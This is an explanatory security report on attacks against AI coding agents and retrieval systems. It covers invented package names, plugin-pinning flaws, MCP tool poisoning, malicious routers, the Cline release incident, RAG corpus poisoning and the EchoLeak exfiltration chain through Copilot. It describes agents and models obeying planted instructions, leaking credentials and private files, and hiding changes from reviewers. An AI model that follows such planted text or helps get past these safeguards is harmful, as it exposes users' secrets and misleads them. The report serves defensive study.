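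Human approval is a poor substitute for these limits. NVIDIA expects developers who face constant requests to start approving them unread, and Gal Weizman of Forever says "everyone just hits 'Trust'" when asked to trust a folder, because the tools are unusable otherwise. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (July 2026) reports that in tests on Claude Code and Codex, automatic approval of commands judged safe did not reliably stop planted instructions either. NVIDIA recommends allowing routine work inside the workspace without asking, blocking the most dangerous actions outright and requiring fresh approval each time for the few that remain, because an attacker could repeat an action later if the system remembered its approval.

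The delay in NVIDIA's test would have reached users through an ordinary code change, so it could have done harm without a network connection or stolen credential. NVIDIA suggests using security agents to check such changes, but those agents would read the same comment that stopped the summariser from reporting the delay. The program was so short that a person who read the changed lines instead of the summary would have seen the delay at once. A reviewer could easily miss it in a change of several thousand lines, so companies that let agents write most of their code also need tests that measure what the program does.

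## Coding agents: packages, plugins and other supplied components

Most software depends on *packages*, ready-made code that other people publish, so a developer who reads every file in her repository still runs a lot of code she has never seen. In a *software supply-chain attack*, which predates AI agents, the attacker tampers with something the victim installs or relies on, so the harmful code reaches her through a source she trusts. Developers download packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. A package can run a script during installation, so a malicious one may take control of the developer's computer before she uses the package.

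A coding agent may choose packages in the developer's place. Tencent (2026) describes an agent that receives a request as vague as "Build a Django website", decides which libraries and versions it needs, adds them to the project's dependency list and installs them. The agent is also a supplied component, and its plugins, outside tools and model connection often come from different companies. Each of these can affect the agent, which holds the developer's credentials. Malware already on the computer can also use an installed agent to search files or run commands.

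### Package names that a model invents

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, collect the invented names and publish malicious packages under them. When a model later recommends one of these names to a developer, her computer installs the attacker's package. This is *slopsquatting*, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim, and registering a name is free. Churilov estimates that querying the models on the scale of his study costs about $1,160.

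In the main early measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. They found, as Churilov reports, that 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026:

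| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini does well in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, is now level with the commercial models, but those have barely improved on their 2024 average, and even that improvement is uncertain. Churilov checked every name against the live registries and removed cases where correct code refers to a real package by a different name, which lowered his own earlier figures by about a fifth. The same correction might also lower the 2024 figures. The questions have been public since January 2025, so they may also be in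 the newer models' training data.

These rates come from single answers, and an agent could do better or worse. It can look up a package before installing it, and if the name doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, perhaps before anyone has read the name.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, which account for 42 percent of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's data. An attacker could therefore reach users of several AI companies by registering a few of them. The registries' rules block some of these names. PyPI and the security firm Socket judged that an outsider could register 53 of the names on an earlier, longer version of the list.

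So far few people seem to have registered the package names that models invent. About six months after the test, 25 of the 2,282 names invented by at least one model had been registered, or about 1 percent, and one of those packages is known to have carried malware. If 4 percent of package mentions are invented and 1 percent of invented names get registered, about one mention in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package, which may be harmless. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public for those six months. The published names were registered no more often than the others, but his sample was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10 percent. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

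Checking that a package exists before installing it prevents failed installations but not slopsquatting, because the attacker has already registered the package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names already belonged to registered packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. They caught these with a second check that scores the name and its registry record. *PackMonitor* (2026) tries to prevent invented names by monitoring the model while it writes, but this too works only if the list of valid packages excludes the attacker's.

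### Compromised extensions and plugins

In July 2025 an attacker got code into version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the VS Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with inappropriately broad permissions. According to Tenable, a security company, the added code ran when the extension started and tried to call the Amazon Q command-line agent already on the victim's computer, but a syntax error made the call fail.

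One common protection is *pinning*. A reviewer approves one version of a plugin, and the marketplace records a hash of its code. The agent is then supposed to install exactly that version, even if the author later publishes different code.

In September 2026 AIR, a company that secures agent add-ons, disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check which version they received. The agents fetch plugins with git, the standard version-tracking tool for code. Git identifies each version by a hash, but it also lets a project's owner label versions, and a label can look like a hash. Anyone who controls a plugin's repository can use such a label to make the agent fetch different code, and the agent then reports that it has installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a separate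 flaw with the same result.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, but the attack still depends on other conditions. An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and waiting or by taking over someone else's. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the swap reaches existing users when the marketplace moves the pin to a newer version. The main form of the attack also fails on GitHub, which rejects labels that look like hashes, although Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub responded by pointing to this rule, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. The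 researchers are right that a rule on one site can't protect an agent that downloads from several.

Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. At the time of disclosure, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that compares what the agent fetched with the pin and stops if they differ.

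AIR built working attacks against all four agents, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. Its headline figure of "millions of agents affected" is the number of agents exposed, not the number attacked. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says its customers were safe. It claims to have found the "first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", which is hard to accept because the Amazon Q incident came more than a year earlier.

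### MCP tools that carry instructions or change later

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that an MCP server can put instructions for the model in the tool descriptions it adds to an agent's prompt, an attack the firm called *tool poisoning*. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that these instructions could make the agent leak private data or take unauthorised actions, and listed products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor as susceptible.

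Suppose a developer connects a currency converter to a coding agent, and the tool's description contains an instruction to include an access key with every request. When she asks for a price in euros, the agent sends the key along with the amount and gives her the correct price, so she notices nothing. An Invariant researcher who blogs as lbeurerkellner (2025) notes that applications typically hide tool descriptions from users, so the developer may have approved the tool based on its name.

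Even a developer who reads a tool's description is protected only until it changes. Willison relays a warning that a tool can look safe when the user approves it and be sending her keys to an attacker a week later. He also relays a concern that when an agent uses several servers, a malicious one can override or intercept calls to a trusted one. This is possible because the descriptions from all the servers go into one prompt, so a currency converter's description can also include instructions for how the model should use the email tool.

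Pinning helps less with remote MCP servers than with plugins. Red Hat (2026) notes that the operator of a remote server can change what it returns without a commit, a review or an automated test. A plugin may therefore match its hash and still connect the agent to a server whose behaviour has changed. The agent's harness could store the tool description the user approved and ask for approval again if it changes, which would catch an altered description but not a hostile instruction in a tool's output. A company can avoid more of the problem by running a reviewed copy of the server on its own machines.

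### Routers that alter the model's response

Some developers connect their agents to models through a *router*, a service that gives access to several models at one address. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* lists reasons for this, including lower cost, easier key management and a fallback when one provider fails. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router receives a request, attaches its own credential for the model provider, forwards the request and passes the response back.

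The router can therefore read and change everything that passes through it. If the model asks to install one package, the router can substitute another, and the agent's harness will run the altered command with the developer's permissions. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that no provider signs its responses in a way that would let the agent detect the change. Better resistance to prompt injection would not help, because the router alters the response after the model has produced it.

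Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through online shops such as Taobao and found 400 free ones in public communities. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* explains that they ran a sandboxed coding agent through each router and executed every tool call that came back. The OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) identifies the team as University of California researchers.

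| What the routers did | Number of routers |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted private key | 1 |

Nine routers is probably an undercount. Crosley reports that two of the nine hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only on certain kinds of project when the agent was running without human approval. A router that waited longer or had a different trigger would have passed the test. But one would expect to find thieves among resold and free services, so the 2 percent rate is weak evidence about routers from established companies.

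Even a benign router can put its users at risk if it is poorly secured or depends on someone else's relay. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoys and saw 99 credentials pass through them in 440 Codex sessions. They also counted 401 sessions in which Codex was already running in autonomous mode, where an altered command might run without anyone noticing.

Researchers tested three defences that a developer can add on her own side: a gate that blocks any action her policy does not allow, a screen for unusual responses, and a log that nobody can rewrite. The gate is the most useful against an altered command because it works even if the command looks ordinary. None of the three can keep a secret from a router once the agent has put it in a prompt. Connecting directly to the model provider removes this attacker, but makes switching between models less convenient.

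### The Cline incident from first entry to affected users

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, explains how a bug report could have led to the release:

1. On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers set up an automated workflow in which Claude read each new issue on GitHub. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.
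2. An attacker could write instructions in an issue's title and so run code in that workflow. The workflow could read Cline's source code but not change it.
3. The workflow shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker could replace files in the cache, and the release workflow would then load them.
4. The release workflow held the credentials for publishing Cline, which the attacker's files could copy.
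5. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem privately on 1 January. Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February, when it removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
6. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. Its only change was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent.
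7. By 11:23 a.m. Cline had published a clean version and revoked the token.

Rizwan says an attacker could use the route through the issue title and the cache, but does not trace how the thief actually got the token. He is more definite about the damage, reporting that Cline compared its releases on every channel with its source code and found no other unauthorised version. The main program in version 2.3.0 was identical to that in the previous version.

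The security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads during those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline fairly calls the impact low, but that depended on what the thief chose to publish. The same token could have published a program that stole every user's credentials. OpenClaw itself also carried some risk, because it gave any later malware on those computers another agent to use.

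Several ordinary precautions would have blocked this attack path. The issue-reading agent didn't need a shell to label bug reports, and the release workflow didn't need a cache that other workflows could write to. Cline could also have tested whether the old token still worked, instead of relying on a management page that failed to list it. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell. Cline now restricts any such automation to read-only access.

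### One poisoned component or one poisoned repository

A planted instruction in a repository works only if a developer opens the repository and their agent follows the instruction. If 1,000 developers open it and the attack succeeds a quarter of the time, as it did against Codex with GPT-5.5 in one of the tests described earlier, the attacker reaches 250 computers. If the same developers install a package with a malicious installation script, the attacker reaches nearly all 1,000, because the attack doesn't depend on a model following an instruction. Popular components also have far more users than most repositories have visitors.

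| Case | Reported reach | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 4,000 in eight hours | Downloads |
| An add-on that AIR built as a test | More than 26,000 | Agents |
| 925 hijacked add-ons that AIR reported | 134,000 | Agents |

These figures are not directly comparable. One company's automated systems may download a package many times, so 4,000 downloads could mean far fewer people. The hijacked add-ons reached an average of about 145 agents each, not many more than a moderately popular repository might reach. AIR's test add-on shows how far an add-on can spread, but AIR had a reason to promote it that an ordinary author may not have.

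A poisoned repository has advantages for some attackers because it can target one company and fewer people are in a position to notice it. By contrast, anyone who installed Cline could have noticed the bad release, which lasted about eight hours. An attack can also start in a repository and lead to a bad release. In Cline's case, one issue on one repository could have led to a release for every user, so a threat model should give the highest priority to repositories whose automated workflows can publish software.

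### Verifying components before and after installation

A *verified hash* confirms that the installed code is the code someone reviewed. Plugin4Shell shows that the check has to cover the files that arrived, since the four agents only checked what they had asked for. The reviewer may also have missed something, so marketplaces need a way to withdraw a component after people have installed it. When JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found 15 malicious plugins in its marketplace, it removed them, banned the seven accounts behind them and disabled the installed copies remotely. Each copy kept working until the user next restarted the editor.

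An *allowlist* restricts the agent to packages, plugins and servers that the company has approved. It is the best defence against invented package names because it rejects any unapproved package, whether or not the package exists. The installation system has to enforce the list, since an agent may ignore one that appears only in its prompt. The list should also specify approved versions, because one that allowed any version of "Cline" would have let in version 2.3.0. Someone has to review each new package, and if this takes two weeks, developers will look for ways around the list.

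Looking for known problems is quicker but catches less. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), GitHub's coding agent checks each new package against a database of security advisories. This check should catch a package with a recorded flaw, but it will miss a malicious package registered too recently to be in the database.

With *delayed updates*, a company waits before installing a new release so that others have time to find problems. A one-day delay would have kept Cline 2.3.0 off its computers. Waiting doesn't help if nobody discovers the attack in the meantime, and it postpones security fixes. Delaying every update would have left a company's agents exposed to Plugin4Shell for longer after the flaw became public, so urgent fixes need a faster process in which a person checks them.

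*Separate release credentials* protect the people who install what a company publishes. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors was in another repository with its own publishing credentials, and the attack through bug reports never exposed them. Since the incident, Cline has stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so a thief can no longer publish with a copied one. Each release now also carries a signed record of the workflow and source code that produced it. But an attacker who got tampered files into the release workflow would receive a valid record for a malicious release, because the approved workflow would have produced it. Cline has therefore removed the shared cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

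## Retrieval systems: planted documents that change the answer

Unlike a malicious package, a planted document can do harm without running, because people may believe the answer it leads to. Suppose a company's assistant cannot pay anyone or run code, and only answers staff questions from an internal wiki, supplier manuals and selected web pages. An employee notices an odd invoice and asks the assistant which number to call about a suspicious payment. If a fraudster has planted a page that gives his own number, and the assistant repeats it, she will report the fraud to him. A filter for hidden instructions would miss this page, as it would miss a false price, because the page contains false information but no instructions.

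### From a document to an answer

A retrieval system prepares its documents in advance and searches them when a question arrives:

1. It splits each document into passages. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested passages of 128 to 512 characters, or very roughly 20 to 80 words.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into its list of numbers, called a vector, and the system stores the vectors in a database.
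3. When someone asks a question, the system converts it into a vector too and scores every passage by how similar the two vectors are.
4. In many systems a second model, the reranker, then reads the question alongside each of the leading passages and puts them in a new order.
5. The system gives the top *k* passages to the language model, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. Researchers often set *k* to 5.

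A common similarity score is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The employee's question becomes (0.8, 0.6), the security team's page on reporting fraud becomes (0.9, 0.4) and a page on booking travel becomes (0.2, 0.9). The fraud page scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the travel page scores 0.70, so the fraud page ranks higher. The score measures only whether a passage is on topic, so a false page on reporting fraud could score just as high as the true one.

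Different people can interfere at each stage:

| Stage | Who can change the result |
|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Anyone who can edit the wiki, upload a file or publish a page that the system collects |
| Splitting and embedding | Staff who run the indexing software, and the supplier of the embedding model |
| Storing vectors | Staff with access to the database, its provider, and anyone who breaks into it |
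| Ranking and reranking | The suppliers of the retriever and the reranker |
| Writing the answer | The developers, through the standing instructions, and the author of every passage that gets this far |

In *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Ward and Harguess (2025) distinguish outside attackers from insiders. Outsiders must first find an open route into the collection, such as a public upload form, while insiders can plant documents immediately. The paper also includes employees who upload a bad document in good faith.

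An attacker who controls the search system doesn't need to plant documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a compromised vector database that returns poisoned results. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) examines a malicious retriever inside an agent that searches several times. In that setting, false results can also change what the agent looks for next and when it stops. Most research on corpus poisoning assumes a weaker attacker who can only add documents.

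### The two conditions

A planted passage must meet two conditions. The system has to retrieve it, and the model has to adopt its claim over whatever else it has read. The chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieval)

Suppose the fraudster's page has an 80 percent chance of reaching the top five results for the employee's question, and the model adopts a false number from a retrieved page half the time. The attack then succeeds 40 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5). If the company adds a reranker that cuts the page's chance of reaching the top five to 20 percent, the success rate falls to 10 percent. Without the reranker, a model that adopted the false number one time in ten would lower the success rate to 8 percent.

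An attacker who plants several passages can raise both the chance that at least one is retrieved and the chance that the model accepts the planted answer. If each of five passages had an independent 50 percent chance of retrieval, the chance of retrieving at least one would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. The true figure would be lower, because passages on the same subject tend to be retrieved or missed together. When several are retrieved, they look like separate sources that agree, which can make the model more likely to accept their answer.

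### PoisonedRAG

The founding experiment is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025). It used three public collections: Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million), both from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (8.8 million), from the web. For each collection, the researchers chose 100 questions with a definite answer, such as who runs OpenAI, and picked a false answer for each. They then planted five short texts per question. The system retrieved five texts for each question, and the researchers counted the attack as a success if the false answer appeared in the response.

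In the harder version of the attack, the attacker knew only the question and could add texts to the collection, but could not read the collection, query the model or use the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded for 97 percent of questions on Natural Questions, 99 percent on HotpotQA and 91 percent on MS-MARCO. Success rates for the other seven models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, ranged from 88 to 98 percent. Knowing the retriever's internal parameters made little difference because the simple method already worked so well.

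Each planted text had one part that resembled the question and another that stated the false answer. Zou and colleagues compared this combination with simpler texts, which shows why both conditions matter. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| What the attacker planted | Planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
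| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Text resembling the question plus a false statement | 96% | 97% |

The system always retrieved copies of the question, but they contained no false information for the model to use. A plain false statement worked better than an instruction here, although the instruction worked better on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, false statements succeeded every time without being tailored to the question, so an attacker would only have needed to write about the right subject.

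The attacker planted only five texts among 2.7 million, but the model sees only the five passages retrieved, and in this experiment nearly all of those were the attacker's. The result shows that an attacker can easily control what is retrieved when nothing else screens the passages. It is weaker evidence of how a model chooses between false and true passages, because the model rarely received a true one. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five, so that the planted ones made up about a tenth, lowered the success rate on HotpotQA to 41 percent.

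The attack would also be hard to notice. In a test with 1,000 other questions, the planted texts changed none of the answers. A company that checked its assistant with a standard set of questions would see no problem unless the set included the question the attacker targeted.

### Longer pipelines and conflicting sources

Later studies tested the original attack in more realistic settings and found that it often does much worse. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on standard question sets but significantly less well on expanded versions. More complex retrieval systems, including agents, were still vulnerable.

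Nie and colleagues found that one reason for the difference is whether the system splits documents and reranks the passages it retrieves. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 88 percent of the time when the system had only a retriever, and 13 percent when they added splitting and reranking. Splitting can separate the part of a planted text that resembles the question from the part with the false answer, and a reranker ranks passages higher if they answer the question clearly by themselves. Newer models helped much less than these steps did. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, both released in 2025, gave almost the same results as GPT-4o in each setting.

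This protection is fragile. Nie and colleagues also built an attack whose planted passages stay coherent however the system splits them, and it succeeded 92 percent of the time in the full pipeline. Their attacker knew more than the one in *PoisonedRAG*, with either a model similar to the victim's reranker or access to its scores. That is plausible if the victim uses a public reranker. The benefit of splitting also depends on passage length. PoisonedRAG's texts typically kept a third of their similarity to the question at 128 characters, or about 20 words, but about 70 percent at 512 characters.

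However, the success rates in this study are probably too high. With only a retriever, GPT-4o's responses contained the correct answer for 33 percent of questions and counted as successful attacks for 88 percent. These add up to 121 percent, so at least 21 percent of responses counted as both. A response that mentions the false answer only to reject it, or that presents both answers, is much less harmful than one that states the false answer as fact.

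A single planted passage can mislead a small model more than a third of the time, even when the model also sees genuine passages. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage beside up to four genuine ones and tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. On HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses, but a second model that judged the meaning found that only 35 endorsed it. On Natural Questions, 42 endorsed it.

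*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also limits the attacker to one text per question, and its attack still outperformed the existing attacks it was compared with. The subject of the document collection may matter too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats it as the main security variable, on the grounds that planted text is harder to detect in some fields than in others. Results from tests on Wikipedia may therefore not apply to a company's own technical manuals.

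### Agents that search repeatedly

*SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2026) warns that an agent that searches several times has more chances to retrieve a planted passage. If each search has a 30 percent chance of returning one, four independent searches have a 76 percent chance of returning at least one. But the agent also has more chances to find a genuine source that contradicts the planted passage. Repeated searching raises the first factor in the formula and may lower the second, so its overall effect is uncertain.

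Experiments on searching agents have produced conflicting results. Zou and colleagues' attack on ReAct, an early design for such agents, succeeded for 72 percent of questions on Natural Questions, 58 percent on HotpotQA and 52 percent on MS-MARCO. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of attack on ReAct and a newer design, WebThinker, with two models each, and the attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time.

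Part of this gap comes from the attackers' goals. Zou and colleagues tried to produce a believable wrong answer to the user's question, while Choi and colleagues tried to produce a fixed harmful response unrelated to the question, which an agent is more likely to discard as irrelevant. Choi and colleagues' low success rates are therefore weak evidence that agents resist plausible falsehoods. Even these failed attacks reduced the share of responses containing the correct answer, from 68 to 44 percent with Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA.

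Choi and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for agents. One planted document matches the agent's first search and suggests a follow-up search on an obscure topic covered only by the attacker's documents. Further documents keep the agent searching that topic until the last one supplies the false conclusion. The attack succeeded between 23 and 78 percent of the time, depending on the agent, the model and the questions. The attacker needs to know what the agent is likely to search for, and some commercial services display their search queries to users.

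All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model might notice a contradiction or a strange detour more often, but these studies do not show by how much.

### Planted texts that make the system refuse

Some attackers want the system to give no answer. For example, a manufacturer might want a shopping assistant to say nothing about a product recall.

A refusal can be easier to cause than a false answer because the attacker doesn't have to get the model to accept a false claim. Developers often tell a model to say it doesn't know if the retrieved passages lack the answer, as the standing instructions in *PoisonedRAG* did. An attacker could fill the top five results with passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, and a model that follows its instructions would then refuse. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*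 (2026) studies retrieval separately, since a document that resembles the question can push out genuine evidence before the model reads anything.

Some defences against false answers make refusals easier to cause. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make the system abstain when the retrieved passages look suspicious. Abstaining is sensible if the attacker wants to spread a false phone number, but an attacker who wants the system to refuse could plant suspicious text on purpose. The system could instead drop the suspicious passages and search again. A team should also count refusals on questions that the collection ought to answer, because a refusal counts as a success for the defence when the attack success rate is based on false answers.

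### Pages and links that bias recommendations

Bias in a recommendation is harder to detect than a false phone number because there is no single correct answer to check it against. If an assistant recommends one accounting program over another, a reader can't easily tell whether a vendor influenced the choice. The vendor's pages may contain only true statements, chosen and worded so that the system retrieves them. Companies have long written pages to rank well in search engines, and no clear line separates that practice from corpus poisoning. Several vendors may also compete to influence the answer to the same question. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) models this situation with rival attackers who each plant a different wrong answer.

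Microsoft (2026) found companies using a more direct method, the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites. Each button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links that appeared in email traffic. All came from real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools made the buttons easy to add.

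Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It is technically memory poisoning, not corpus poisoning, but the two can work together. An assistant that remembers a site as authoritative may give its pages more weight in later searches, and Microsoft warns that this trust could extend to comments strangers leave there.

These figures count attempts and don't show how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. The findings are still good evidence that ordinary businesses will use hidden instructions to influence assistants. Users can check and delete what their assistant remembers, but they have no similar way to inspect the pages behind a biased search.

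### Controlling and tracing what enters the collection

The most direct defence is to restrict who can add or edit documents. A company can let only the security team edit the page on reporting fraud, and can require a second person to approve changes to bank details or safety instructions. Ward and Harguess recommend checks inside the organisation as well as at its public entry points, because an insider is already past the outer defences. These restrictions are much weaker for a system that searches the open web, because the company can choose which sites to include but not who writes on them.

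Strict admission rules can also exclude genuine documents. A rule that rejects everything without a verified author would block the fraudster's page, but it might also block the only manual for an old machine. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* therefore measures both how much planted text such rules stop and how much genuine evidence they remove.

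*Provenance* is a record of where a passage came from, including its author, source and date. The system has to attach this record to every passage when it splits a document, or it can't distinguish the security team's sentences from a stranger's. It can then use only approved sources to answer sensitive questions. For the fraud-reporting number, the assistant would use the security team's page and ignore every other page, however closely it matched the question. After an attack, the company can also use provenance to find and remove everything else the planted document's author added.

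Provenance does not prove that a passage is true. An intruder who takes over a security employee's account can put a false number on the approved page, and the record will list the employee as the author.

Simpler defences have done poorly. Zou and colleagues tried rewording each question before the search, which reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97 to 87 percent. They also tried removing duplicate texts, which had no effect because the planted texts all differed. Dahal and Xiong added an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, endorsement of the false answer rose from 35 to 61 percent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 percent on Natural Questions.

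### Answering from each passage separately

Normally the model reads all five passages together, so one persuasive falsehood can affect how it interprets the others. RobustRAG, a defence that Nie and colleagues describe as "isolate-then-aggregate", separates the passages. In a simple version, the model answers the question five times, using one passage each time, and the system takes the majority answer. A planted passage can then change only one of the five answers.

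With *k* = 5, an answer needs three votes. Suppose every planted passage produces the same false answer:

| Planted passages | Genuine passages with the right answer | Genuine passages with no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Right answer, 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Right answer, 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | False answer, 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | No majority; the false answer leads 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | False answer, 5 to 0 |

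The case in the fourth row is probably common, because many retrieved passages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. If the system accepts the leading answer, two planted passages are enough to determine it. If the system requires three votes, it refuses to answer, which may also be what the attacker wants. Retrieving more passages helps only if the correct answer appears in several of them, and a company may list its fraud-reporting number on just one page.

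Counting votes by source makes the defence stronger. If one author wrote all five planted passages, those passages count as a single vote. This works well inside a company with verified accounts, but less well on the web, where an attacker can publish under many names.

Dahal and Xiong tested a voting method adapted from RobustRAG. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, it cut endorsement of the false answer from 42 to 20 percent. With five planted passages, the rate was 57 percent, in line with the table's last row. On HotpotQA, voting barely helped even against one planted passage. Many HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two documents, which a model given one passage at a time can't do, so the genuine passages may have produced few correct votes.

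TrustRAG, which filters out suspiciously similar passages and then tries to resolve conflicts among the rest, did better in the same tests. With five planted passages, the model endorsed the false answer for about 10 percent of questions in HotpotQA and 3 percent in Natural Questions. But the stronger attack that Nie and colleagues designed still succeeded on 69 percent of Natural Questions when GPT-4o used TrustRAG. The true rate could be considerably lower, because some responses counted as successes may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it, which TrustRAG's conflict-resolution step encourages.

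## Retrieval systems: how private documents leak

An attacker who gets a document into a prompt can use it to steal information as well as to spread a false answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, answers an employee's questions by searching her mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Only employees can use it, but anyone who knows her address can email her. When a search returns both a stranger's email and a confidential file, both go into the same prompt, and an instruction in the email can affect what the model does with the file.

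Private text can also leak without a planted instruction. An assistant may show an employee a file the company wanted to keep from her, because someone shared it too widely or because the software failed to enforce a restriction. Someone who copies the search database may be able to reconstruct documents from the vectors it stores. A control that prevents one of these leaks often does nothing about the others, so a threat model should list them separately.

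### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the team's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public sources. It had four steps:

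1. An attacker outside the company emails an employee. The email contains instructions but no malicious attachment.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about her work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. Her browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the private information in it, to the attacker's server.

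The last step works because a web address can include extra text after the name of the site, and a server can log the whole address of every request. If the extra text is a project's budget, the attacker reads the budget in the log, even if there is no image at that address.

Microsoft had safeguards against most of these steps:

| Safeguard | What it was meant to stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|
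| A classifier that screens text for injections | Planted instructions reaching the model | It let the email through |
| Removal of outside links from answers | An employee clicking a link that contains private data | It missed some links and images |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | Requests to a stranger's server | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on |
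| References to the sources of an answer | An outside email influencing an answer unnoticed | Copilot left the email out |

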